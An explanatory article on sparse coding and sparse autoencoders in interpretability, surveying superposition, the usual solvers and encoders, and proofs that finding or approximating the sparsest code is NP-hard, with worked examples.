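# Computational hardness of sparse coding and what it means for sparse autoencoders

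## Sparse codes, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding is the task of writing a vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large collection. The collection is called a *dictionary*, each vector in it is an *atom*, and the list of weights, nearly all of them zero, is a *sparse code*. Neuroscientists and signal-processing engineers have worked on this task since the 1990s. In the 2020s it became a main tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network computes internally. There the vector is an *activation*, the list of $m$ numbers that a network produces at one layer for one input, such as one word of a text. If researchers can write an activation as a weighted sum of a few atoms and say what each atom stands for, they can interpret the activation.

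The usual tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on a large sample of activations. It learns a dictionary and computes the code of each activation in one quick step. No known algorithm finds the best code in reasonable time for every dictionary and every activation, so an SAE approximates it, and the approximation can be poor for several different reasons.

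### More features than dimensions

The obvious units for reading a network are its neurons, the single coordinates of an activation. They are often poor units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is *superposition*: the network uses more features than it has dimensions. A *feature* here is a direction in activation space that the network uses for one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation is

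$$y = x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_n d_n = Dx,$$

where the $m \times n$ matrix $D$ has the directions as its columns. When $n$ is larger than $m$, the directions cannot all stand at right angles to one another, and each feature leaks a little into the readings of others.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in very small networks. They trained a network to squeeze five features into two numbers and then rebuild all five. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, as a regular pentagon.

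In the pentagon example, let the five directions have length 1 and stand 72° apart, numbered in order around the circle. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, so that $y = d_1 + d_2$. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the inner product of $y$ with its direction. For feature 1 this gives 1.31 instead of the true value of 1, as Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety*; the extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2. The five readings are 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62 and −0.50. Setting the negative ones to zero leaves the correct two features, each about a third too strong.

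If features 1 and 3 are present instead, the activation is $d_1 + d_3 = 0.62\, d_2$. The readings are 0.19 each for features 1 and 3, and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. No method of reading can distinguish this case from feature 2 alone at strength 0.62, because both produce the same activation. Two dimensions can therefore hold five features only if any two of them rarely occur together.

Levine gives the classical estimate that the number of directions in $m$ dimensions whose pairwise inner products all stay below a small $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially with $\varepsilon^2 m$. A real layer with thousands of dimensions can therefore hold an enormous number of nearly perpendicular features, provided that few are active on any one input.

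How well features can be recovered depends on the decoding method as well as on their directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two on-off features, each on with probability $p$, are stored in a single number, $y = x_1 - x_2$. Estimating $x_1$ as the positive part of $y$ and $x_2$ as the positive part of $-y$ fails only when both features are on. At $p = 0.05$, this method recovers about 95% of each feature's variance, whereas the best linear formula recovers 50% however rare the features are.

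The idea that large language models store their features this way is a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks but said it was very unclear how much carries over to real ones. Everything below uses $y = Dx$ with a sparse $x$ as the working model.

### Two problems and their usual solvers

In the first problem, *sparse inference*, the dictionary is given and the code is wanted. Write $\|x\|_0$ for the number of non-zero entries of $x$, a quantity known as L0. The task is

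$$\min_x \|x\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|y - Dx\|_2 \le \varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon = 0$ if the code must rebuild the activation exactly. A close variant fixes a budget of $k$ non-zero entries and minimises the error. The direct method tries every set of $k$ atoms and fits the weights for each by least squares. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, run many of their tests with 16 atoms of which 3 are active, and there the direct method has 560 sets to try. With 32,768 atoms and 32 active ones, both ordinary values for an SAE on a language model, there are about $10^{109}$.

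The second problem is *dictionary learning*: given $p$ activations, find the dictionary as well. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, state it as a joint minimisation over $D$ and one code per activation,

$$\min_{D,\,x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(p)}} \ \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \Big[ \|y^{(i)} - D x^{(i)}\|_2^2 + \lambda R(x^{(i)}) \Big],$$

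where $R$ is some measure of non-sparsity and $\lambda$ sets its price. Practitioners hold every atom at length 1, since otherwise the minimiser could cut a size-dependent penalty for free by making the atoms longer and the weights smaller. The classical algorithms alternate. They solve for the codes with $D$ fixed, then improve $D$ with the codes fixed, and repeat, so that sparse inference sits inside the inner loop of dictionary learning.

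Three families of solver for sparse inference come up again and again. The most common replaces the count $\|x\|_0$ by the sum of absolute values, $\|x\|_1$, or L1:

$$\min_x \|y - Dx\|_2^2 + \lambda \|x\|_1 .$$

This is the *Lasso*. The version that minimises $\|x\|_1$ subject to $Dx = y$ is *basis pursuit*. Both problems are convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The L1 penalty still produces exact zeros, because an atom stays out of the code as long as its inner product with the residual $y - Dx$ is at most $\lambda/2$ in absolute value.

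Iterative thresholding solves the Lasso. *ISTA*, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, takes a step that lowers the squared error and then pulls every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount:

$$x_{t+1} = S_{\eta\lambda}\big(x_t + 2\eta\, D^\top (y - D x_t)\big), \qquad S_\tau(v) = \operatorname{sign}(v)\max(|v| - \tau,\, 0),$$

where $\eta$ is a small enough step size. *FISTA*, the fast version, applies the same step to a point a little further along the last direction of travel, in one common form $x_t + \frac{t-1}{t+2}(x_t - x_{t-1})$. The guaranteed distance from the optimal objective then shrinks like $1/t^2$ instead of $1/t$.

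*Matching pursuit* is a greedy algorithm. It starts with the remainder $r = y$ and repeatedly picks the atom $j$ with the largest $|d_j^\top r|$, adds $d_j^\top r$ to that atom's coefficient, and subtracts $(d_j^\top r)\, d_j$ from $r$. *Orthogonal matching pursuit* refits all the chosen coefficients by least squares after every pick, so it never picks the same atom twice. It stops after $k$ picks or when the remainder is small. On the pentagon activation $d_1 + d_3$, both algorithms pick $d_2$ with weight 0.62 and stop with no remainder. This is the sparsest code, but the activation was produced by $d_1$ and $d_3$.

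### The sparse autoencoder

Sparse coding reached language models in stages. Olshausen and Field introduced it in 1996 as a model of how the visual cortex represents natural images. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces the work that followed, including work on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in older language software. Faruqui and colleagues made these vectors sparse in 2015, and people could then pick the odd word out of a group 71% of the time, compared with 57% with the raw vectors. Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to the layers of the language model BERT in 2021. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and, independently, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, replaced the iterative solver with an SAE.

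An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* turns an activation into a code, and the *decoder* turns the code back into an activation:

$$\hat{x} = \sigma\big(W(y - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{y} = D\hat{x} + b .$$

$W$ is an $n \times m$ matrix, $b$ and $c$ are vectors of constants, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The columns of $D$ are the learned dictionary, and each coordinate of $\hat{x}$ is a *latent*. The word keeps apart what the SAE has learned and the features that the network really uses, which may differ. In the original design, $\sigma$ is the *ReLU*, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, and training adjusts all the parameters together to minimise

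$$\|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\hat{x}\|_1$$

on average over the sample. Apart from the added constants, this is the dictionary-learning objective with the L1 penalty. What has changed is that the codes are no longer free variables: they must come out of the encoder.

Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder to the decoder by setting $W = D^\top$, because they expected the direction that detects a feature to also be the direction that defines it. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ. If ISTA starts from $x_0 = 0$ and allows only non-negative weights, its first iteration gives $\operatorname{ReLU}(2\eta D^\top y - \eta\lambda)$, a matrix product followed by a threshold. A tied ReLU encoder has exactly this form, so it approximates sparse coding in the way one iteration of ISTA does. It has no counterpart to the later iterations, which correct the first estimate by comparing its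 reconstruction with the activation.

Later designs mostly change $\sigma$, partly because the L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients. If an activation contains a single atom with strength $a$, the value of $x$ that minimises $(a - x)^2 + \lambda x$ is $a - \lambda/2$, so even a perfectly trained SAE underestimates the feature's strength. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage with *TopK*, an activation function proposed in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013). TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of $W(y-b)$ and sets the others to zero. This fixes L0 directly, so the training loss can be the squared error alone.

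TopK gives every activation the same number of latents, whether its content is simple or rich. *BatchTopK*, as Shi and colleagues describe it, selects latents across a whole batch of activations, so $k$ is only the average number per activation. *JumpReLU* gives each latent $i$ a learned threshold $\theta_i$, passes the input $t$ through unchanged when $t > \theta_i$, and returns zero otherwise. Its training penalises L0. Because L0 is a count, its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it directly, so the method substitutes an artificial slope near the threshold.

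All four encoders still make a single pass over the input. In TopK and BatchTopK, whether a latent is active depends on how its pre-activation ranks against others, which is not true of a plain ReLU. But none of the four subtracts the part of the input it has already reconstructed and then encodes the remainder.

### What amortisation saves

An iterative solver does *per-sample inference*, solving a new optimisation problem for each activation. An SAE does *amortised inference*, in which training produces one fixed function that outputs codes for all activations, so the compute-intensive search happens once and its result is reused for every later activation.

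An SAE needs far less computation to encode an activation than an iterative solver does. The SAE's encoder takes one product with an $n \times m$ matrix. Each iteration of ISTA or FISTA takes two products of that size, one with $D$ and one with $D^\top$, and a solver may need tens or hundreds of iterations. Matching pursuit takes about one such product per atom it picks. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had $m = 512$ and $n = 4{,}096$, so each encoding takes about 2 million multiplications. Encoding each of their 8 billion training activations once takes about $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ multiplications, and running a hundred iterations of ISTA on each would take some 200 times as many. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents and used GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

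The saving comes with an *amortisation gap*, which is how much worse the encoder's code is than the best code for the same activation and dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the gap cannot be zero. A code can be judged by the value of the objective (squared error plus penalty) or by comparing it with the true code, and the two measures can disagree. In the pentagon, a code that uses only $d_2$ reconstructs $d_1 + d_3$ perfectly at a lower penalty than the true code, but it contains none of the right features.

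Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs partly for speed and partly because they feared that iterative dictionary learning might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot read. An SAE encoder resembles one of the network's own layers, so the next layer could plausibly read whatever the encoder can. The argument has some force, but it assumes that the network must read features in a single layer. A deep network has many layers after the one under study and could separate a mixture of features over several of them. Shi and colleagues report that later proponents of the argument also left it empirically untested.

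### What NP-hard means

Bricken and colleagues support their worry by remarking that exact compressed sensing, their name for sparse inference, is NP-hard. This term comes from complexity theory, the study of how an algorithm's running time grows with the size $n$ of its input. An algorithm counts as feasible if its running time grows *polynomially*, like $n^2$ or $n^3$, but not if it grows like $2^n$. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to need a search. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. That would mean P = NP, which nearly all complexity theorists believe is false.

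Sparse inference fits the pattern. Given $k$ atoms, least squares quickly confirms whether they can rebuild the activation, but finding them seems to require searching through all sets of $k$ atoms. This difficulty arises only when $k$ grows with the problem, because with $k$ fixed at 3, the number of sets grows only like $n^3$.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is correct for every dictionary and every activation. A problem can be NP-hard because of a small family of contrived dictionaries, even if typical cases are easy. For many random dictionaries, basis pursuit finds the exact code when that code is sparse enough. NP-hardness alone therefore does not explain why an SAE failed on a particular language model. One would also have to show that the model's activations resemble the hard cases.

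When the sparsest code is hard to find, a natural response is to accept an approximate answer. An algorithm has *approximation factor* $c$ if its code never uses more than $c$ times as many atoms as the sparsest one. With a factor of 2, an activation whose sparsest code uses 10 atoms gets a code with at most 20. Guaranteeing a small factor is easy for some NP-hard problems, but for others guaranteeing even a large factor is NP-hard.

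### Four causes of failure

If an SAE returns codes or atoms that do not match the true features, one possible cause is worst-case hardness. In that case, the right answer is the optimum of a well-posed problem, but the instance is too hard for any feasible algorithm to solve.

The encoder may also be too simple for the task, even when a feasible algorithm exists. In the pentagon, let only one feature be active at a time, with any strength. Matching pursuit gets every case right at the first pick. A ReLU encoder cannot. To keep latent 2 silent whenever feature 1 or feature 3 is active alone, its row of $W$ must have no positive inner product with $d_1$ or with $d_3$. But $d_1 + d_3$ is a multiple of $d_2$, so the row has no positive inner product with $d_2$ either, and the latent does not respond to its own feature. (TopK with $k = 1$ does pick out the right latent here, so how much an encoder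 lacks depends on its activation function.)

A third cause is a training objective whose optimum is not the true dictionary. Shi and colleagues discuss an example from Chanin and colleagues in which two features have perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the second occurs only together with the first, as "dog" occurs only together with "animal". The activations are then $0$, $d_1$ and $d_1 + d_2$. With the true dictionary, the L1 penalty for $d_1 + d_2$ is 2. A dictionary that holds $d_1$ and a unit atom along $d_1 + d_2$ reconstructs all three activations equally well and reduces that penalty to $\sqrt{2}$, but its "animal" latent does not activate on dogs. A stronger solver would not help, because it would reach the wrong optimum more reliably.

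Finally, the data may not determine a single dictionary. If two features always occur together and in the same proportion, the activations contain only their sum, and infinitely many pairs of directions explain them equally well. *Identifiability* means that data of the given kind fit only one dictionary, up to the order and scale of its atoms. Without it, the choice between candidate dictionaries is arbitrary, even with unlimited computing time and a perfect encoder.

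## Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard

Garey and Johnson included exact sparse inference, where $Dx = y$, in their 1979 catalogue of hard problems, under the name "minimum weight solution to linear equations". Natarajan proved in 1995 that the version with an error tolerance, $\|Dx - y\|_2 \le \delta$, is NP-hard, and Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda proved the same in 1997 for the version with a fixed limit of $k$ atoms. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues trace this history in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*. They also found gaps in the published proofs for the version that adds a penalty $\lambda$ for each atom, and supplied a new proof.

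All of these proofs use a *reduction*, a polynomial-time procedure that converts any instance of a known hard problem into an instance of sparse inference.

### From set cover to sparse codes

The older problem is *set cover*. Given $m$ elements and a list of $n$ sets of them, the goal is to find the smallest number of sets that together contain every element. A cover is *exact* if no two of its sets overlap. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) turns set cover into sparse inference as follows.

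The dictionary $D$ has one row per element and one column per set, with $D_{ij} = 1$ if element $i$ belongs to set $j$ and 0 otherwise. Let $y$ be a column of $m$ ones. Row $i$ of $Dx = y$ then requires the weights of the sets containing element $i$ to add to 1.

If $x$ solves the equation, every element $i$ must belong to a set with a non-zero weight, since otherwise row $i$ would be $0 = 1$. The sets with non-zero weights therefore form a cover, so a code with $k$ atoms yields a cover with $k$ sets. Conversely, giving each set in an exact cover weight 1 and every other set weight 0 solves the equation, because each element lies in exactly one set of the cover and so every row adds up to 1. An exact cover with $k$ sets therefore yields a code with $k$ atoms.

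A cover with overlaps need not yield a code, because elements in the overlap can add up to more than 1. Tillmann therefore needs set systems in which overlaps make no difference, and takes them from a theorem of Moshkovitz. The theorem gives a way to translate any logical formula into a set system and a number $k$. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the system has an exact cover with $k$ sets. If none does, every cover, overlapping or not, needs at least $(1-\alpha)\ln(m)\,k$ sets, for any fixed constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The sparsest code has $k$ atoms in the first case and at least $(1-\alpha)\ln(m)\,k$ in the second, so finding it would show whether the formula is satisfiable. Deciding satisfiability is NP-hard, so sparse inference is too.

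The problem remains hard if a small error is allowed. An uncovered element contributes 1 to $\|Dx-y\|_2^2$, so for any $\delta$ below 1 the atoms must still cover every element. The problem also remains hard if the weights are restricted to non-negative numbers, as they are with a ReLU encoder. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the code built from an exact cover contains only zeros and ones, so the restriction never excludes it.

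Nguyen and colleagues' own proof concerns the objective $\|y - Dx\|_2^2 + \lambda\|x\|_0$, which resembles the training loss of a JumpReLU SAE. It uses sets of exactly three elements, so an exact cover has an objective value of $\lambda m/3$. A code with $q$ fewer atoms reduces the penalty by $\lambda q$ but leaves at least $3q$ elements uncovered, which adds at least $3q$ to the squared error. The exact cover therefore has the lower objective value when $\lambda < 3$. Nguyen and colleagues leave $\lambda \ge 3$ open, but the limit depends only on the scale of $y$. If every entry of $y$ is $c$ instead of 1, the same argument works for every $\lambda$ below $3c^2$.

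All of this assumes that P ≠ NP, which nobody has publicly proved or refuted. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) described the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026, and *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of unpublished AI breakthroughs the same day. A proof that P = NP would undo the hardness results, though the algorithm it implied might still be far too slow to run.

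### Three solvers on one instance

This example uses six elements, numbered 1 to 6, and nine sets: $A = \{1,2,3\}$, $B = \{4,5,6\}$, $T = \{2,3,4,5\}$ and the six singletons $\{1\}, \dots, \{6\}$. Scaling each column to length 1 changes the weights in a code but not the choice of atoms. The scaled column for $A$ is $(1,1,1,0,0,0)/\sqrt3$, and the scaled column for $T$ is $(0,1,1,1,1,0)/2$. The activation is $y = (1,1,1,1,1,1)$.

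No single atom is a multiple of $y$, but atoms $A$ and $B$, each with weight $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$, reconstruct $y$ exactly. No other pair covers all six elements, so $A + B$ is the unique sparsest code. Brute force finds it after at most 45 least-squares fits, one for each single atom and each pair.

Orthogonal matching pursuit misses it. The inner products with $y$ are 2 for $T$, 1.73 for $A$ and for $B$, and 1 for each singleton, so the algorithm takes $T$ with weight 2. The remainder is $(1,0,0,0,0,1)$. $A$ and $B$ each contain only one of the two remaining elements, so their inner products with the remainder are 0.58, while those of $\{1\}$ and $\{6\}$ are 1. The algorithm takes both singletons in turn and stops with three atoms. Its reconstruction is perfect, so one cannot tell from the error that a sparser code exists.

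*Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) gives a test for atoms that can prevent an algorithm from finding the sparsest code. The test approximates each atom outside that code as closely as possible using the atoms inside it, then adds up the absolute weights. If the total is below 1 for every outside atom, orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit both find the sparsest code. For $T$, the weights on $A$ and $B$ are 0.58 each and the total is 1.15, so the guarantee fails.

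A one-pass encoder does worse. Consider a TopK encoder with $k = 2$ whose rows equal the atoms. It keeps the two largest of the same inner products, which means $T$ and one of $A$ and $B$ (they tie). With $T$ and $A$ it outputs the reconstruction $(1,2,2,1,1,0)$, whose squared error is 3. $T$ alone would have had a squared error of 2, so the second atom makes the reconstruction worse. Even if least squares refits the two weights, the error is 1.5, a quarter of the squared length of $y$. Replacing TopK with a common threshold does not help, since any threshold low enough to admit $A$ and $B$ also admits $T$. (An encoder whose rows differ from the atoms could get this particular activation right.)

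Basis pursuit does find $A + B$. The total absolute weight is $2\sqrt3 \approx 3.46$ there and 4 for the greedy code. To confirm that nothing is cheaper, take the vector

$$v = (\sqrt3 - 0.8,\ 0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0.4,\ \sqrt3 - 0.8).$$

Its inner product is exactly 1 with $A$ and with $B$, 0.8 with $T$, and at most 0.93 with any singleton. Hence for every code with $Dx = y$,

$$2\sqrt3 = v^\top y = \sum_j x_j\, v^\top d_j \le \sum_j |x_j| = \|x\|_1 .$$

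The L1 method fails when we add two more sets, $U = \{1,2,5,6\}$ and $V = \{1,3,4,6\}$. Every element now lies in exactly two of $T$, $U$ and $V$, so half of each set adds up to $y$. The scaled atoms therefore each have a weight of 1, for a total of 3. This is less than the 3.46 for $A + B$, so basis pursuit returns the three atoms, although $A + B$ is still the sparsest code. Because basis pursuit runs in polynomial time, it must fail on some set systems unless P = NP, and this example shows that eleven atoms in six dimensions are enough.

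### Approximate answers are hard too

The three-atom codes above are only one atom too long, but Tillmann's reduction rules out a general guarantee of getting that close to the sparsest code. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm had an approximation factor below $(1-\alpha)\ln m$. It would return fewer than $(1-\alpha)\ln(m)\,k$ atoms for a satisfiable formula, which is impossible for an unsatisfiable one, so counting the atoms would decide whether the formula is satisfiable. So no such algorithm exists for any constant $\alpha$ unless P = NP. The same holds with $\ln n$ in place of $\ln m$, because $m$ and $n$ are polynomially related in these instances.

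The assumption can be this weak because of work on set cover. Feige had obtained the logarithmic threshold under a stronger assumption, and Moshkovitz's theorem depended on a conjecture. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved that approximating set cover within $(1-\varepsilon)\ln n$ is NP-hard for every $\varepsilon > 0$. According to *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021), they did this by proving a weaker form of the conjecture that was enough for Moshkovitz's argument.

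At $m = 4{,}096$, $\ln m$ is about 8.3. This only gives a sense of scale, because the theorem describes growth as $m$ increases and doesn't set a factor for any particular $m$.

A stronger assumption rules out a larger factor. If some problems in NP have no quasi-polynomial algorithm (one whose running time is $n$ raised to a power of $\log n$), then no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of $2^{\log^{1-\varepsilon} n}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$. Amaldi and Kann showed this for exact reconstruction, and Amaldi showed it for reconstruction with an error. The factor grows faster than any power of $\log n$ and more slowly than any power of $n$. Tillmann calls the assumption firmly believed, but it could be false even if P ≠ NP.

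These results allow the algorithm extra atoms but set a strict error limit. An SAE can use extra atoms and also make larger errors. *Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) studies algorithms that are allowed both, given that an exact code with $k$ atoms exists. Its warm-up proof stacks $r$ copies of the set cover dictionary vertically and lengthens $y$ to match. An exact cover still gives an exact code. If no small cover exists, any code with fewer than about $k \ln n$ atoms leaves the same element uncovered in every copy, so its squared error is at least $r$. With enough copies, $r$ exceeds $M^{1-\delta}$, where $M = rm$ is the new number of dimensions and $\delta$ is any fixed constant between 0 and 1. An algorithm that kept its error below that level with so few atoms would again decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

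Their main theorem applies even to much looser approximations. It rules out every polynomial-time algorithm that uses at most $k \cdot 2^{\log^{1-\delta} n}$ atoms and keeps the squared error within $n^{C_1} m^{1-C_2}$, for any positive constants $\delta$, $C_1$ and $C_2$. It assumes that some problems in NP have no quasi-polynomial algorithm, even a randomized one. Using no atoms at all gives a squared error of $m$, so the permitted error is close to trivial. But the theorem does not rule out an algorithm that always leaves a fixed share of the squared length unexplained, say a tenth, because $m/10$ exceeds the permitted error once $m$ is large enough compared with $n$. An SAE's reconstruction typically does leave some such share, and these proofs don't settle whether that looser task is hard.

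### How many supports there are

The set of atoms that a code uses is its *support*. Brute force over all supports of size $k$ takes about $n^k$ steps, which is polynomial while $k$ stays fixed but hopeless for realistic values of $k$. An SAE with $n = 16{,}384$ latents, of which $k = 34$ are active, has

$$\binom{16384}{34} \approx 6 \times 10^{104}$$

possible supports, or about $10^{105}$. A machine that tested $10^{18}$ of them every second would need some $10^{87}$ seconds for a single activation.

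A cleverer exact algorithm probably can't avoid most of this work in the worst case. *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* (Gupte and Vaikuntanathan, 2021) shows that, for each fixed $k \ge 4$, finding the best $k$-atom approximation takes essentially $n^k$ time if a standard conjecture about graphs holds. The conjecture is that no algorithm is appreciably faster than exhaustive search at finding the $k$ nodes in a weighted network that all link to one another with the smallest total link weight.

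The translation gives each node an atom and each pair of nodes a row. For a pair joined by a link of weight $w$, both atoms have the entry $2\sqrt w$ in that row, and the target is $\sqrt w$. A few extra rows force the code to use exactly $k$ atoms, each with a coefficient close to 1. If the code uses one or neither of the pair's atoms, it misses the target by $\sqrt w$, and the squared error is $w$. If it uses both, it misses by $3\sqrt w$, and the squared error is $9w$. Rows for pairs without a link are built the same way, with a very large number in place of $w$. The code with the smallest error therefore selects the fully linked group of $k$ nodes with the smallest total link weight.

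Unlike an SAE's dictionary, this one has many more rows than columns. For three or more nodes, its atoms are linearly independent, so any exact code is unique and easy to compute by solving linear equations. Choosing the best $k$ atoms is hard when no choice fits exactly, so sparse inference with errors can be hard even without superposition. When an exact $k$-atom code does exist, Gupte and Vaikuntanathan cite an algorithm that takes about $n^{k-1}$ steps, which is still impractical for $k = 34$.

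### Random instances

The proofs so far all use specially constructed instances, so random instances could still be easy. Complexity theorists do not know how to rule this out by assuming only that P ≠ NP. *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) instead bases the hardness of random instances on the assumed hardness of a lattice problem. A *lattice* is the set of all whole-number combinations of the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{B}$. In the lattice problem, someone picks a vector $z$ of $d$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, and publishes $\mathbf{B}z$ plus a small error. The task is to recover $z$. Researchers believe that this is hard for many matrices $\mathbf{B}$, and closely related problems underlie the new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

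Sparse inference doesn't require whole-number weights, so the reduction has to use sparsity to produce the signs. It divides the $d$ signs into $k$ blocks and creates one atom for every possible pattern of signs in each block. With $d = 12$ and $k = 3$, each block has four signs and 16 patterns, which makes 48 atoms. Extra rows in the dictionary force the code to use one atom from each block with a weight near 1, so a three-atom code specifies all twelve signs. The remaining rows are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution whose correlations depend on $\mathbf{B}$.

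Gupte and colleagues compare solvers by how their error depends on the *restricted eigenvalue* $\zeta$, which measures how much the dictionary can shrink a nearly sparse combination of atoms. It is zero if some such combination cancels out entirely. The bound on the Lasso's squared error grows like $1/\zeta^2$, while the bound for exhaustive search does not depend on $\zeta$. The reduction shows that an algorithm that sufficiently improved on the Lasso's dependence on $\zeta$ would also beat Babai's rounding algorithm, the classical fast method for the lattice problem.

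Gupte and colleagues also obtain a distribution of sparse inference problems that is hard on average, starting from random lattice problems that are provably as hard as the worst ones. Each inference problem has only one correct answer, so the difficulty is purely computational. However, the dictionaries are degenerate, with $\zeta = 0$. A second theorem covers dictionaries whose entries are almost all independent Gaussians. These dictionaries have so few dimensions relative to $k$ that many sparse codes fit the activation, and finding even one is hard. An interpretability researcher would gain little from finding one, since the activation would not determine which code was the true one.

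The lattice assumption is less certain than P ≠ NP. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page lists a report from 1 December 2026 that unreleased Claude models found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography. If the flaws extend to these lattice problems, the evidence that random instances are hard would weaken, but the NP-hardness proofs would not be affected.

### What the hard instances look like

The set cover dictionaries are hard because their columns overlap, not because they contain extreme numbers, since every entry is zero or one before scaling. Foster and colleagues build theirs from random subsets of a base set and the complements of those subsets. Two random halves of a base set have an inner product of about 0.5 once scaled to length 1, whereas the typical size for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is 0.016. No small group of these columns comes close to the vector of ones unless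 it includes a subset and its complement, so the solver has to find the right complementary pairs among columns that otherwise look random.

When the reconstruction has to be exact, hard instances must involve cancellation. Gupte and colleagues observe that the Lasso recovers the true code from an error-free activation whenever $\zeta$ is above zero, so any NP-hardness proof for that case must produce dictionaries with $\zeta = 0$. The eleven-atom example has $\zeta = 0$ because $T + U + V - \sqrt3 A - \sqrt3 B = 0$, where the letters stand for the scaled atoms. Conditions such as incoherence and restricted isometry make recovery easy by ruling out such cancellations among small numbers of atoms.

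A bad dictionary also doesn't make the problem hard by itself. In *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports*, Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos (2025) prove that for essentially any dictionary, if the $k$ active atoms are chosen uniformly at random, a polynomial-time algorithm can accurately estimate the noise-free activation with high probability. They infer that the problem is hard only when an adversary chooses the active atoms to suit the dictionary.

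The result is only partly encouraging for SAEs. The algorithm guarantees a small reconstruction error, but it does not guarantee finding the right atoms. The number of dimensions it needs grows with $k^4$, which is about 1.3 million for $k = 34$, before including the other factors. The features of a language model also do not switch on in uniformly random groups. For example, when the "dog" feature switches on, so does the "animal" feature.

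NP-hardness also has a more basic limit in what it implies for an SAE, because the reductions treat the dictionary as part of the input and use it to encode the logical formula or the network. A trained SAE has one dictionary, and only the activation varies. Tropp notes that sparse approximation is NP-hard "if the dictionary is unrestricted" and that looking for a good algorithm for one particular dictionary is still reasonable. Fixing the dictionary does not guarantee that the problem is easy, though. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes a lower bound by Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan, who construct a fixed matrix for each problem size and need a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

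## When sparse recovery becomes easy

Engineers routinely solve sparse inference problems. For example, a magnetic resonance scanner can rebuild an image from far fewer measurements than the image has pixels, because the image has a sparse code in a suitable dictionary. *Compressed sensing*, the study of such recoveries, is consistent with the hardness proofs because each of its theorems covers only dictionaries that meet some extra condition. Engineers can often meet the condition by choosing what the scanner measures. Interpretability researchers can't choose a trained network's feature directions, which were set during training and may or may not satisfy any of these conditions.

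### When the sparse code is unique

No solver can find the true code if the activation does not determine it. The *spark* of a dictionary $D$ is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that if the spark is above $2k$, no activation has two different codes with at most $k$ atoms each. Suppose two such codes, $x$ and $x'$, give the same activation, so $Dx = Dx'$. Then $D(x - x') = 0$, and $x - x'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. Because the spark is above $2k$, the only such vector that $D$ sends to zero is the zero vector, so $x = x'$.

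Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the pentagon has a spark of 3. This guarantees that codes with one atom are unique, but not codes with two, which is why $d_1 + d_3$ can equal $0.62\,d_2$. In $m$ dimensions, any $m$ randomly drawn directions are independent with probability 1, so a random dictionary has the largest possible spark, $m + 1$. With a random dictionary in 4,096 dimensions, every code with up to 2,048 atoms is therefore unique.

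This figure concerns only whether the activation determines a unique code. Finding that code may still require the search over supports. The spark also does not account for groups of atoms that are nearly linearly dependent, and with such a group a tiny error in the activation can change which code fits best.

### The coherence bound

The *mutual coherence* $\mu$ of a dictionary with unit-length atoms is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. It gives a simple recovery guarantee through Tropp's test, which requires that the absolute values of the weights used to approximate each atom outside the support sum to less than 1.

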